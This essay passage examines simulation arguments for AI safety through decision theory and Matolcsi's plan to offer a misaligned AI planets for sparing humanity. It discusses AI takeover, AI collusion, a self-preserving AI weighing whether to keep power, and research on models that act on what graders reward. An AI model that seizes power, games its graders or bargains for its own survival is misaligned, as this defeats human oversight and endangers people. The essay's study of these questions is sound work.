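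Decision theorists disagree about whether a simulated person should consider the original person's behaviour when deciding what to do. Causal decision theory recommends the act that would cause the best outcome. Evidential decision theory recommends the act one would most like to learn one had chosen. Functional decision theory recommends the choice that has the best results if every instance of the same decision procedure makes it. The closely related updateless decision theory recommends the policy that would have looked best before one learned anything about one's own situation.

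*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the difference with psychological twins who sit in separate rooms and each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. A causal reasoner defects because she can't affect her twin's choice and defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Twins who both reason this way get $1,000 each, while twins who are evidential or functional reasoners cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

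An original person and an exact simulation are twins of this kind, though billions of years may separate them. If the simulators are our descendants, the original person made the decision long before the simulation began, and a causal reasoner will say that nothing a simulated person does can change it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such pairs to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but someone who sees one add 6,288 and 1,048 and display 7,336 can be fairly sure that the other will display the same answer for the same sum. Functional reasoners treat their decision as the answer to a sum that both people are working out.

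### When the work is worth its cost

Suppose that one original person has N exact simulations. Each instance of the person, simulated or original, sacrifices c by working on AI safety. The work produces a gain of G only in the original history, because the simulations stop too early for it to bring any benefit. G already accounts for the small chance that one person's work changes the outcome.

Someone who chooses a single policy for all the instances, and cares about everyone equally, compares one gain of G with N + 1 costs. They should work if:

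G > (N + 1)c

A causal reasoner considers only what their own instance brings about. If they give each instance the same probability, their chance of being the original is 1/(N + 1). They should work if:

G/(N + 1) > c

This is the same condition. The first person multiplies the cost by the number of instances, and the second divides the gain by it.

Suppose there are a million simulations, and working uses 1 unit of value per person but produces a billion if the person is the original. A policy under which everyone works then yields a net gain of about 999 million. A causal reasoner has a one in 1,000,001 chance of producing the billion, so working produces about 1,000 units on average and uses 1. Both the causal reasoner and someone choosing a policy for everyone should therefore work, even though each is 99.9999% sure of being simulated. They should stop only if there are about a billion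 simulations or more.

A gain of a billion times the researcher's sacrifice is plausible if the future is as long as in the main example, where the original history contains 10¹⁶ people. If one career reduces the chance of losing nearly all of them by one in a billion, it saves about ten million lives on average. If the researcher gives up a hundredth of a life's happiness, the gain is a billion times the sacrifice. With only 100 billion future lives at stake, the gain would be 10,000 times the sacrifice, and a million simulations would be more than enough to make the work not worth doing.

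*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* explains why the two calculations agree whenever the total payoff is the sum of the separate instances' payoffs. Choosing the best plan in advance means weighting each instance's payoff in proportion to the probability of the world that contains it. Someone who answers a third in the Sleeping Beauty problem gives each instance a probability in that same proportion, so they weight the payoffs the same way.

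### When the number of simulations is uncertain

So far we have assumed that N is known. Suppose instead that someone, before taking their own existence into account, thinks there is a 10% chance of a million exact simulations and a 90% chance of none. The expected number of instances is 100,001, so the best policy to choose in advance is to work if G is more than 100,001 times c. Whether they reach the same answer after taking their existence into account depends on which decision theory they combine with which rule for assigning probabilities. In the table, everyone cares about all instances equally, and SSA uses a reference class that contains only the instances.

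| Way of deciding | Chance of being original | Works if G is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy chosen in advance | not used | 100,001c |
| Causal, with SIA | 1 in 100,001 | 100,001c |
| Evidential, with SSA | 90% | 100,001c |
| Causal, with SSA | 90% | 1.1c |
| Evidential, with SIA | 1 in 100,001 | about 1,000,000c |

The causal reasoner who uses SSA gives the copies too little weight. If G is 1,000 and c is 1, they expect to gain about 900 by working, but the policy of working loses about 99,000 on average. The evidential reasoner who uses SIA counts the copies twice. They first use the number of possible copies to become more than 99.99% sure that the simulations exist, and then add up the loss to every copy. If G is 500,000, they refuse to work, although the policy of working gains about 400,000 on average.

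*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* has a smaller example of double counting. Sleeping Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and each time she chooses Left or Right. Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 if it landed tails. Always choosing Left earns 2.5 on average, and always choosing Right earns 2. An evidential reasoner who gives tails a probability of two-thirds values Left at 5/3 and Right at 8/3. She picks the worse plan because she counts the second tails awakening in both her probability and her payoff.

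*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) accordingly pairs causal decision theory with a general form of the one-third answer, and evidential decision theory with a form of the one-half answer. Someone who rejects the best advance plan as a standard can still defend another pairing. For safety work with a gain of a billion and a loss of 1, the choice of pairing makes no difference, because doing the work is the better option in all five rows of the table.

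### People who care only about themselves

The theories differ more sharply for someone who cares only about their own instance. Nearly all of G goes to other people, and a one-in-a-billion improvement in a researcher's own chance of survival is worth far less than a career. Such a person would need another reason to do the work even if they were certain they were original.

Selfish people might have a reason to work on AI safety if the original history's success also benefited simulated people. Suppose that whoever controls the future runs the same simulations, but only a civilisation in control of its AI gives the simulated people a pleasant afterlife. A selfish causal reasoner who is almost certainly simulated sees almost no benefit in working, since nothing they do inside a simulation can change the original history. An evidential reasoner regards their own decision to work as good news,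 because it means the original person decided to work too. A functional reasoner treats the two decisions as one. The evidential and functional reasoners should work if the value of the afterlife, multiplied by the increase in its probability, is greater than c, the value of what they give up by working. If the increase is one in a billion, the afterlife has to be worth more than a billion times c.

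Evidential reasoning can also discourage a selfish person from safety work for a bad reason. In a standard problem that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential reasoner refrains from smoking because choosing to smoke would be evidence of having the lesion. Causal and functional reasoners smoke because refraining wouldn't remove the lesion.

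Selective simulations create the same problem. In an earlier example, working on AI multiplied a person's odds of being simulated by 80,000. An evidential reasoner who dreads being switched off might turn down a job in AI safety because accepting it would be strong evidence that they are simulated, although turning it down would not make them original. Some versions of evidential decision theory avoid this mistake. In one version, a person's desire to smoke already provides the bad news, so smoking adds no further evidence. Someone who notices that they want to work on AI could likewise reason that this desire already provides the evidence and that taking the job adds none.

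Armstrong shows that selfishness is ambiguous when a person may have copies. A "physically" selfish person cares about one particular body and places no value on a world in which an identical person exists instead. A "psychologically" selfish person cares about whichever identical person exists, provided there is only one. In a version of his coupon bet where a coin toss decides whether to create one copy or two, a physically selfish person should pay up to 67p for the coupon and a psychologically selfish person up to 50p.

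The gap is much wider when there is a 10% chance of a million simulations. By the same reasoning, a physically selfish person should work on AI safety only if their personal benefit from it, if they are original, is more than 100,001 times the cost. For a psychologically selfish person, 1.1 times the cost is enough.

### Inexact copies

Simulations of people may not be exact. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik expects simulations run by different superintelligences to vary in many small details. He thinks simulations of the same person will usually still make the same decisions, because a brain's decisions don't usually depend on whether one random neuron fires.

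Copies are most likely to choose differently when the decision is close. Armstrong considers a version of the Sleeping Beauty bet in which each agent has an independent 50% chance of valuing a ticket at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because of its colour. The agents can rely on making the same decision if the price is below about 67p or above about 72p, but not between those prices. Outside that range, he calls the assumption that they will decide alike self-confirming, because it comes true if both make it. Similarly, if there are a million simulations and the cost of safety work varies by 5% between instances, the instances might disagree when the gain is between about 1 million and 1.05 million, but not when it is a billion.

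An imperfect copy weakens the connection between two choices without removing it, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. To see how weak it can be, consider a woman who has learned for certain that she is simulated, so that she can't rely on a chance of being the original. Her decision to work raises the probability that each of the other N instances works, including the original, by an amount d. An evidential reasoner in her position should work if:

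dG > c + dNc

With the usual numbers, d only has to be slightly more than one in a billion. A weak correlation reduces the expected gain, but it also reduces the expected loss to the other instances.

The condition is harder to meet if the simulations resemble one another much more than they resemble the original. If a million simulated people run the same program and decide to work, they lose a million units of value in total, even if that program only loosely matches the original person. To meet the condition, their decision must then raise the probability that the original works by at least 0.1%.

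Someone who has not learned that they are simulated can justify working on AI safety without assuming that their decision is correlated with those of the other instances. If every instance decided independently, each would still have a one in 1,000,001 chance of being the original and an expected gain of about 1,000 from working. Tomasik got the same formula for comparing long-term and near-term projects whether all the copies choose alike, the simulated people share one way of thinking and the original has another, or every simulated person is different. Vassar's reasoning about Napoleon can therefore justify the work in cases where Tallinn's second answer can't.

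### Histories that never happened

Both kinds of reasoning require that simulated people have originals outside the simulation. A commenter on *Our Reality* objected that simulators who want to know about alien civilisations may simulate ones that never existed, in which case the people in them have no originals. Tallinn's tree search could produce a great many histories that never happened, since every branch changes something. Tomasik adds that our simulators may have given our world its own laws of physics or performed miracles in it.

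Suppose that for each original person there are a million exact simulations and another 999 million simulated people whose histories never happened. They are all deciding whether to work on AI safety, and none of them can tell which kind of history they are in. If they all work on it now, a billion and one people make a sacrifice for each gain of G, so a gain worth a billion of those sacrifices is just too small to justify this.

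This problem disappears if the universe is so large that every physically possible history happens somewhere. Tallinn assumes this, but the commenter deliberately did not. The ratio of simulated to original people still matters, though. If simulators study unusual, volatile histories much more often than those histories occur, they would create many more simulated people for each original in them. If our history is one of these, N is larger for us than it is on average.

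Another commenter on the same post thought that nobody would bother to simulate us unless our decisions were correlated with decisions that do control huge amounts of resources. This is plausible if the simulators want to predict what real civilisations will do, because a simulated history is useful to them only as far as people in real histories behave similarly. Simulators who want entertainment don't need any such correlation. Even for simulators who want predictions, the argument supports only a loose correlation between our decisions and those of many strangers, who may differ from us in whatever makes a person choose safety work.

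### What the simulators learn from us

Tallinn's first answer doesn't require an original. If each simulated instance's work is worth s to the simulators' world, the policy of working is worthwhile when:

G + Ns > (N + 1)c

When s is larger than c, the work is worthwhile however many simulations there are. But s could be negative. If a million simulated people each give a hostile simulator information that does 1,000 units of harm, the total harm cancels a gain of a billion units in the original history.

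Tomasik considers this answer weak for four reasons. Simulators who wanted to learn about the universe would do better to use artificial intelligences than a world full of primates, few of whom do research. If they only want to watch how a civilisation develops, it isn't clear that we should do one thing rather than another. They would also learn little from a single simulation, as they would from one response in a survey of 5,000 people. Finally, we may oppose their values.

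His first reason holds for simulators who want help with physics, but not for simulators who want to know which AIs civilisations build, since they have to study civilisations. His second reason is harder to answer. If simulated people worked harder on safety, a simulator might expect to meet more AIs that share their makers' values, and prepare for peace rather than war. It might also decide that those AIs would be easy to exploit. A participant in the discussion of *Our Reality* thought that simulated people should care only about which conclusions their simulators draw, but admitted not knowing which to hope for.

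The third reason is less convincing to someone who doesn't rely on causal decision theory. Imagine that a simulator will make peace with its neighbours only if most simulated civilisations take safety seriously. No single civilisation is likely to change the outcome, so a causal reasoner may see no benefit in trying. But if people in many simulations reason alike, a policy of taking safety seriously could change what most civilisations do.

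*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* gives a simple example of how causal reasoning goes wrong when the payoff of each choice depends on the others. Experimenters wake Beauty on three days, erasing her memory each time, and she presses Left or Right on each. She earns $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it every time. Whether she presses Left on both other days or Right on both, pressing Right today earns her an extra $100. If she reasons causally, she therefore presses Right every day and earns $100, when pressing Left every day would have earned her $200. The loss comes entirely from considering each choice on its own, since the game involves no coin toss and no dispute about probabilities.

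Vladimir Nesov, in the comments on *Our Reality*, suggested that our choices could also matter through simplified models with no people in them, because even these must reflect how we decide in order to predict us correctly. For anyone who accepts correlated choice, such models increase our influence on the simulators without adding anyone who loses out from our choices.

### Help that works inside a simulation

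A safety researcher also gives up other ways of doing good, such as treating the sick or improving the lives of animals, which can succeed even in a simulation that stops in ten years. Tomasik argues that if we have many simulated copies, helping in the near term becomes more valuable relative to trying to improve the far future, because it benefits someone in every simulation as well as in the original history.

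If each instance could instead provide near-term help worth h, then h replaces c in the inequality, and safety work is better only if G is more than (N + 1)h. With a million simulations and a gain of a billion units, safety work is better than near-term help worth 100 units per instance but slightly worse than near-term help worth 1,000.

It might seem that a longer future must eventually settle the matter in favour of safety work. Tomasik points out that a larger future can also contain more simulations. If advanced civilisations devote a fixed share of their resources to simulating periods like ours, G and N grow in proportion and the size of the future cancels out. Unless that share is extremely small, this leaves approximately:

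value of long-term work ÷ value of near-term help = T × D ÷ F

T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of experience in the far future than one today. Tomasik sets it at 10,000, mainly because a small part of future experience might be enormously more intense than ours. D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future. He sets it at a thousandth, combining a factor of ten because it is harder to tell whether a long-term project will do good or harm with a factor of a hundred because later generations may undo its effects. F is the share of future experience that consists of simulations of whole planets about to colonise space, which he guesses is a millionth.

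With these values, long-term work is ten million times as valuable as near-term help. Even if F were 100%, it would still be ten times as valuable. But near-term help is ten times as valuable as long-term work if F is 1% and T is 1, meaning that future experience is no more intense than ours. Tomasik considers all the inputs very uncertain. He tentatively favours long-term work, but thinks it is too early to conclude that it is always better.

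Near-term help loses much of this advantage if simulators leave most people out. In the earlier example of selective simulation, only one apparent person in 80,000 was conscious. A million such simulations, plus the original history, would multiply the value of helping a random stranger by only about 13.5 instead of a million. Tomasik doubts that accurate simulations would be so selective, because our friends have to behave believably, and so do their friends. He suspects it would be easiest to simulate every human mind alive at the time.

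### Does the question change any decisions?

Robert Miles, who expected a useful simulation to share the outside world's physics, concluded in the comments on *Our Reality* that the question is "not really decision-relevant". Shared physics isn't enough to establish this, because it only gives an act the same immediate effects in both worlds. A project whose benefits arrive in a century is worth much less in a simulation that stops in a decade. The inequality supports Miles's view better, at least for people in his position. If two safety projects cost the same and have benefits only in the original history, a causal reasoner divides both gains by N + 1, so the number of simulations doesn't affect which is better. Someone who has already decided to work on AI safety can therefore usually ignore the question when choosing between projects. It matters more to someone deciding between AI safety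 and distributing malaria nets, since the nets also do good inside simulations.

The question could also matter if some actions are useful only to simulated people. Another commenter argued that simulations are so numerous that even a small chance of escaping ours, perhaps by negotiating with its owners, is worth more than anything we could do for the original history. With a million simulations, an action worth only 1,000 units to each simulated instance would be worth a billion units in total. But nobody has identified an action that can be expected to help, and Bostrom advises against trying to "hack the simulation".

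Bostrom advises living much as one would anyway, which is close to Miles's view, though Bostrom thinks the simulation hypothesis may have many weak implications. He makes a partial exception for superintelligence, and adds that a superintelligent AI may act differently if it thinks it could be in a simulation.

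## Promising future simulations to an AI so that it spares humanity

An AI that has just taken control of the world has as much reason as the people in it to wonder whether that world is simulated. If it is, the simulators may be watching how the AI treats humanity. Rolf Nelson suggested exploiting this doubt on a message board in 2007, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later discussed the idea briefly as "anthropic capture". *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) turned the idea into a concrete offer, in response to Nate Soares, who had argued that simulation arguments won't save us from a misaligned superintelligence.

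### The offer

The plan has four steps:

1. Humanity's AI transition goes well, and our descendants come to control a large part of the universe.
2. They simulate many civilisations that are about to build superintelligence. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that can take over a planet but has not yet built much smarter successors.
3. When a misaligned AI takes over in a simulation, they watch what it does. To pass, it must prevent other dangerous AIs from appearing and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also change its own code so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, and it must do this before it tries to find out whether it is simulated.
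4. If the AI passes, they reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, the most it can expect is a server to run on.

An AI that takes over in an original history can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to make the same change to its code. It can then conquer the rest of the universe. As it expands without being stopped, it will become more confident that its history is the original, but by then its code will prevent it from harming the people on Earth.

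Matolcsi would give an AI ten planets for leaving humanity alone, with a deduction for each person killed in the takeover, and ten more for improving Earth in ways its inhabitants don't mind. An AI that spared only part of the population, or killed everyone but kept them running as conscious uploads, would still get two planets. To avoid rewarding only AIs that take over, he would give at least as much to a capable AI that chose not to scheme and let its makers align it.

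These may not be transition simulations as defined earlier, because Matolcsi would prefer the simulated humans to have no experiences, or to be played by willing actors from outside the simulation. If that would let the AI tell it was in a simulation, he would make the humans conscious and give them an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed. He thinks the argument should also make humans suspect that they are in a simulation, though his own consciousness is some evidence that he is not in exactly the kind of simulation he proposes.

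### When sparing humanity is a good bet

Take an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the real universe and values every planet equally. If it is original, sparing humanity means giving up one planet. If it is in one of the proposed simulations, sparing humanity earns it ten, and the simulated planet it gives up is worthless to it. Let p be its credence that it is in such a simulation, and suppose that the only alternative is that it is original. Its expected gain from sparing humanity, in planets, is:

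10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

The break-even credence is 1/11, or about 9%. At a credence of 50% the AI expects to gain 4.5 planets, and at 5% it expects to lose 0.45 of a planet. If the AI gives up c to spare humanity and the reward is R, the break-even credence is c / (c + R).

One planet may be far too low an estimate of c. The fastest way to start colonising space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would kill everyone on it. An AI that avoided this would start later, and galaxies move out of reach as the universe expands. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses three galaxies, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Allowing for aliens who might claim space first, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million. He thinks humanity would offer about one part in ten million in return, because enough people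 would want to save their families.

| What the AI gives up if it is original | What it receives if it is in a paying simulation | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 planet | 10 planets | 9% |
| 1 planet | 1,000 planets | 0.1% |
| 1 part in 100 million of reachable resources | 1 part in 10 million | 9% |
| 1 part in 100 million of reachable resources | 10 planets | almost 100% |

An AI that only wants to survive is easier to bargain with. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor aligned with humanity, give it a 50% chance if it merely spared people, and at most 25% if it harmed them unnecessarily. Suppose such an AI thinks it is equally likely to be original or in one of these simulations. If it is original, it expects to survive for certain by keeping power, but gives itself a 95% chance if it hands power over. Its overall chance of survival is then 97.5%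 if it hands power over, 75% if it only spares people and at most 62.5% if it harms them unnecessarily. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected in the comments that other civilisations could manipulate such an AI just as easily, so humanity would have to compete with them for whatever the AI gave up.

The bargain does little to protect people during the takeover itself. An AI rushing to defeat its rivals would give up some of its ten planets if killing millions of people made victory more likely. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) treats the industrial expansion afterwards as a separate cause of death. AIs might boil the oceans or dismantle the Earth if they cared less about keeping people alive than about expanding quickly. A promised reward could give them enough reason to spare people at that stage.

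### What the successful worlds pay

Matolcsi regards his plan as essentially a form of acausal trade. In worlds where humanity keeps control of AI, humans give planets to misaligned AIs, and in return the AIs spare humanity in worlds where it loses control.

Suppose humanity succeeds in one of every 100 histories like ours, and the successful civilisation runs 100 simulations, each offering the AI ten planets for sparing humanity. There are then 100 simulated AIs for every 99 original ones, so an AI that has taken over should put its chance of being in a simulation at about 50%. If the AIs accept the offer, the successful civilisation gives up 1,000 planets, and humanity keeps the Earth in the other 99 histories. With only one simulation and a reward of 1,000 planets, the AI's credence would fall to 1%, but its expected gain would still be about ten times its expected loss. An AI that simply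 adds up expected planets would therefore care about the total reward, not the number of simulations. Matolcsi would still run many, because he doubts that the first AI to take over will reason so neatly, and a high chance of being simulated might sway it more than a small chance of a huge reward.

This is a bad deal for anyone who wants the largest possible total of happiness, since humans in the successful world give up about ten planets for each Earth they save. Matolcsi wants it anyway because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed. Soares had suggested that successful humans might prefer to keep the resources, because one big universe could be more than twice as much fun as two small ones. This baffled Matolcsi, because Soares had warned parents that AI would probably kill their children. He thought Soares should stop invoking children in his warnings if he would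 not spend a billionth of the future's resources to prevent their deaths.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wasn't sure he would make this trade either. He thought a successful civilisation could recreate Earth in its own universe, perhaps more easily than it could secure Earth's survival elsewhere. He also pointed out that the trade multiplies humanity's successes but can't replace them, because only successful worlds have anything to offer. Matolcsi largely agreed, but thought the trade would take few enough resources for a minority to supply them. If the 8 billion people alive today one day divided the universe equally, 80 of them would own one part in 100 million of it.

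### Whether anyone can promise this now

Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, advised against a firm commitment because acausal trade could be dangerous in ways nobody yet understands. He suggested promising only to think carefully about the plan once humanity is safe. Wei Dai doubted that a commitment was possible, since nothing people do today can bind what they become after the transition. He compared it to a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, then ignores the vow as an adult.

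Matolcsi wanted a commitment because he feared that, after a million safe years, his future self might decide that ten planets were too much to give strangers. He thought a rich adult would probably honour a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of their money on action figures. Wei Dai answered that this fraction matters little to a rich person today because extra money does them less and less good. The same fraction would matter more to future utilitarians, who could turn every additional planet into more happiness.

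Matolcsi ended up with a weaker promise. If he lives to see humanity succeed, and no serious new objection has come up, he will advocate the plan and, if necessary, spend a significant part of his own resources on it.

A promise could be enough even if the AI doubts it. Alexey Turchin pointed out that the AI won't know whether humans will keep their word, and might put the chance at 50%. In the example with 100 simulations, this lowers the AI's credence that it is in one from about 50% to 34%, still well above 9%. Greenblatt thought an advance commitment mattered only under fairly narrow assumptions. If successful humans care about other worlds as much as their own, they will want to follow through when the time comes, and an AI that can predict this doesn't need a promise.

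### How often humanity has to succeed

Soares's main objection was that there may be too few successful worlds to buy humanity's survival in all the failed ones. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success may be unsure whether nearly all the possible futures branching off from today succeed or nearly all fail. Their estimate doesn't imply that 20% of those futures succeed. If nearly all fail, and success would take 75 lucky coincidences that each have an even chance, there are about 4 × 10²² failures for each success. Even if the successful worlds gave everything they own, they would struggle to buy a single star for each failure.

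Matolcsi replied that the help could come from any civilisation similar enough to ours for someone in it to think of the same plan, including one whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago, and not only from futures that branch off today. Greenblatt argued that even a few decades of divergence were enough. If Soares's career lowers the risk by one in ten billion, and his birth depended on tiny accidents about 35 years ago, then small accidents since then can shift humanity's chances by far more than Soares's figure allows.

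Soares accepted that going back 50 years would allow for many different outcomes, because different people would be born. But he thought the people in such early branches would be less like us and would have many more doomed populations to choose from. He had picked 75 coincidences because that is roughly the point at which successful worlds no longer have enough stars to give one for each failure. He thought the odds were obviously worse than that for people who can already see the AI's factories coming towards them, but was less sure about people today.

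Greenblatt admitted that a success rate of one in ten billion would still make trade difficult. If each misaligned AI lost only a planet, a successful civilisation could compensate all of them with ten billion planets, fewer than a large galaxy probably contains. But if delay made each AI lose one part in 100 million of its resources, the successful civilisation would need 100 times everything it owned. The plan is therefore much more sensitive to delay than the figure of ten planets suggests.

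Civilisations could also insure one another. Greenblatt imagined three planets that each have an independent 50% chance of losing control of AI. If they all agree that any survivor will reward the AIs elsewhere for sparing their makers, everyone is safe unless all three fail, so the risk drops from 50% to 12.5%. Soares answered that nobody shares health insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. A competent civilisation could work out that it was competent and leave the pool. Greenblatt replied that the smoker could have joined at the age of ten, and that civilisations should likewise join before they know how competent they are. This is a good answer only if failures are fairly independent. If all three planets fail for the same reason, such as alignment being too hard for any species at their level, no survivor is left to reward the AIs.

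### Whether the AI can tell

Matolcsi expects the simulations to be convincing, because the simulators can control the AI's senses and even interfere with its thinking. If an AI was certain of humanity's incompetence, the simulators could make it doubt its own calculations by giving simulated AIs the same false certainty. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) extends the idea to agents that see no possible rival. The simulators would change what appears to be logically true, so that an agent wrongly concluded that nobody could ever challenge its power. They would then reward the agent if it spared some resources for the weak.

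Soares also objected that the simulators don't know exactly which civilisations failed, so they have to guess, and most of their guesses will be histories that never happened. He compared this to guessing the current arrangement of molecules in a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box. Plausible arrangements are easy to describe, but almost none of them would return to the corner if time ran backwards. He argued that if the simulators are choosing among 2ᴺ plausible histories, an AI in an original history should divide its credence in being simulated by about 2ᴺ.

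The reply was that the AI doesn't know which histories are original either. Suppose half of civilisations align their AI, and each of those runs two simulations of a takeover. A new misaligned AI that knows only this should be two-thirds confident that it is simulated. Learning the strength of gravity or the name of its creator shouldn't change that confidence, for the same reason that learning which books are on a shelf doesn't matter in Carlsmith's argument.

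The two men negotiated a bet on the question, which judges would decide. Before they could place it, Soares conceded that his argument about guessing was wrong. He still thought that the simulations were unnecessary, because a powerful civilisation could approach a misaligned AI openly and offer it one star for the surviving humans and a second as profit. He also expected that buyers might want humans for strange purposes, so the outcome would more likely be weird than nice.

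He had a separate objection for AIs that care about what happens to each of their copies. He argued that creating a million copies that will do badly unless they cooperate is a threat, and that a sensible AI ignores threats so that nobody gains by making them. Matolcsi denied that his offer was a threat, because he wants every simulated AI, including those that refuse, to be glad that it exists. For the same reason, he sees no way to deter an AI whose existence is constant misery, since it could infer from its misery that no decent simulator had made it.

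### Competing offers

Lucius Bushnaq wrote that a misaligned AI that conquered the universe could also simulate young AIs and reassure them that they can safely pursue their own goals. If misaligned AIs usually win, they can run more simulations than humans can.

Simulations that offer the AI no reward for either choice don't affect its decision. If the reward for sparing humanity is ten planets, the AI should spare humanity whenever it is at least a tenth as likely to be in a simulation that gives this reward as in the original world, however many other simulations there are. To cancel the human offer, a rival would have to reward AIs for not sparing humanity. Matolcsi doubts that one would, since an AI that values all planets equally has no reason to give up several planets to gain one. Humans would give up several for the Earth because they care about the people on it.

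Bushnaq suspected that the simulations would not change the bargain. If humanity has a small chance of winning, it can expect a share of the future roughly proportional to that chance, and he saw no guarantee that this would keep people alive for a billion years rather than one. Soares added that other AIs would also make offers, such as two planets of paperclips in exchange for one planet of staples.

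### Would doubt alone make AI safe?

Some writers argue that no promise is needed. They start from Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that an AI that had enclosed the Sun would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income by letting sunlight through to Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would not hand over just because he could afford it. *Alignment by default* instead uses the figure to argue that the AI should let the sunlight through if it thinks there is even a one in a billion chance that someone is testing whether it spares its creators.

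That threshold is so low because it is based on the AI losing something as valuable as the Sun's entire output if it fails the test. If passing gains it only ten times what it gives up, the break-even credence is again 9%. *How I learned to stop worrying and love the shoggoth* proposes a bolder wager, modelled on Pascal's, and asks what harm an AI could suffer by being aligned if it is not simulated. A paperclip maximiser would lose nearly the whole universe, since full alignment requires much more than sparing one planet.

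A commenter on *Alignment by default* pointed out that simulators might reward the opposite conduct. They could be testing how well the AI designs a shell around the Sun, or looking for the most efficient way to get rid of humanity. Let s be the AI's credence that simulators will reward it for sparing people, and k its credence that they will reward it equally for not doing so. If each reward is worth the Sun's whole output, it should spare people when:

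s − k > 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

If s is one in a million and k is zero, the expected reward is about 2,000 times the loss. If k is instead two in a million, the AI should kill everyone even if it would lose nothing by sparing them. So the small amount of sunlight at stake doesn't settle whether the AI should spare humanity unless there is some reason to think that s is larger than k.

The reply was that hardly anyone would build a simulation to reward the killing of humans, so deaths would usually be a side effect that an AI could easily avoid. This makes s > k plausible, but simulators who reward speed or efficiency would also count towards k if sparing people slowed the AI down. By the end of the exchange, the post's author claimed only that we don't know whether AI will be aligned by default. Matolcsi offers a reason to favour s, since he published his plan mainly so that a future AI could read it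 and learn that some humans would reward it for sparing humanity.

*A neglected alignment strategy* adds that several AIs would find it hard to rebel together, because any of them might be working for the simulators. It argues that as the number of AIs grows, the chance that at least one is an informer approaches certainty. But such informers exist only in simulations, so the chance can't exceed the AIs' credence that they are simulated.

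### Whether AIs would try to please a distant judge

All these arguments depend on an AI acting on guesses about who is judging it. There is now some evidence that training can produce this tendency. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported on what they call reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They taught versions of one model that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training more often did what the grader rewarded. The graders were part of the model's own training process, so the study doesn't show that a model would make sacrifices for simulators it had never encountered.

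If models did extend this habit to distant judges, it could work against humanity. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) raises the speculative possibility that some AIs would help with a takeover because they expect future AIs to reward them for it. Humans who promised planets in return for mercy would then be competing with the rewards expected from those future AIs.

In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) proposes training AIs to believe that they live in a simulation, so that they behave as well unobserved as they do under supervision. He compares them to psychopathic people whose antisocial behaviour decreases when they believe that someone is always watching and that consequences are inevitable. Unlike Matolcsi's offer, this training gives the AI no evidence for the belief. An AI capable of taking over the world could probably work out that its makers had chosen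 the belief for its effects, and would then need some other reason to keep it.

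## Other proposed changes to AI strategy

Matolcsi's plan uses the possibility of simulation to influence an AI. Other writers ask what people should do about AI, besides continuing safety work, if they may be simulated themselves. Their proposals include building an AI that defers to higher powers, writing the simulators a letter, and slowing AI development to keep the simulation running.

To judge such a proposal, we need to know what the simulators would have to be like for it to work, what we would lose by following it if we are not simulated, and whether the opposite advice has equal support. If an action is as likely to annoy the simulators as to please them, their existence gives us no reason to take it, however many simulations there are.

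### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that humanity should take account of powers far greater than itself when it builds AI. He defines the cosmic host as the entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, which includes any other universes. If we are simulated, the host includes our simulators. It could also consist of superintelligences in distant parts of a very large universe, or of gods. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, since any one of these possibilities would be enough.

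He suggests that the host may have norms, just as countries have the Geneva Conventions. Members could develop these norms by dealing with one another or, if they never meet, by predicting one another's choices, as in acausal trade. Advanced civilisations might also converge on similar values. Even hostile members could support a common norm, as two countries at war may both wish someone would force them to stop.

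Humans would have a selfish reason to respect these norms if the host treats us based on how we behave. Bostrom thinks we may have moral reasons too, because a guest should follow the rules of the house even when they seem odd. He adds that if there are moral truths to discover, the host has probably made more progress on them than we have.

He concludes that any superintelligence we build should become a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates with others and doesn't insist on getting its own way. This may be technically easier than fully aligning an AI with human wishes. Developers could, for example, aim for goals that a limited amount of resources can satisfy. Humans have goals like this, since most would prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. An AI with the same preference would have less reason to fight its neighbours.

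Bostrom also suspects that the host wants us to build superintelligence, because humans know little about the host's norms and can do almost nothing beyond one planet. A simulator could create the AI it wanted, but it might have reasons not to interfere. He compares it to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but refuse to use a serum that would guarantee it. This requires a particular kind of simulator, since one that only surveys the goals of new AIs needn't care which result our simulation produces. Such a simulator might still hope that original civilisations build cooperative AIs, and our choices could be correlated with theirs.

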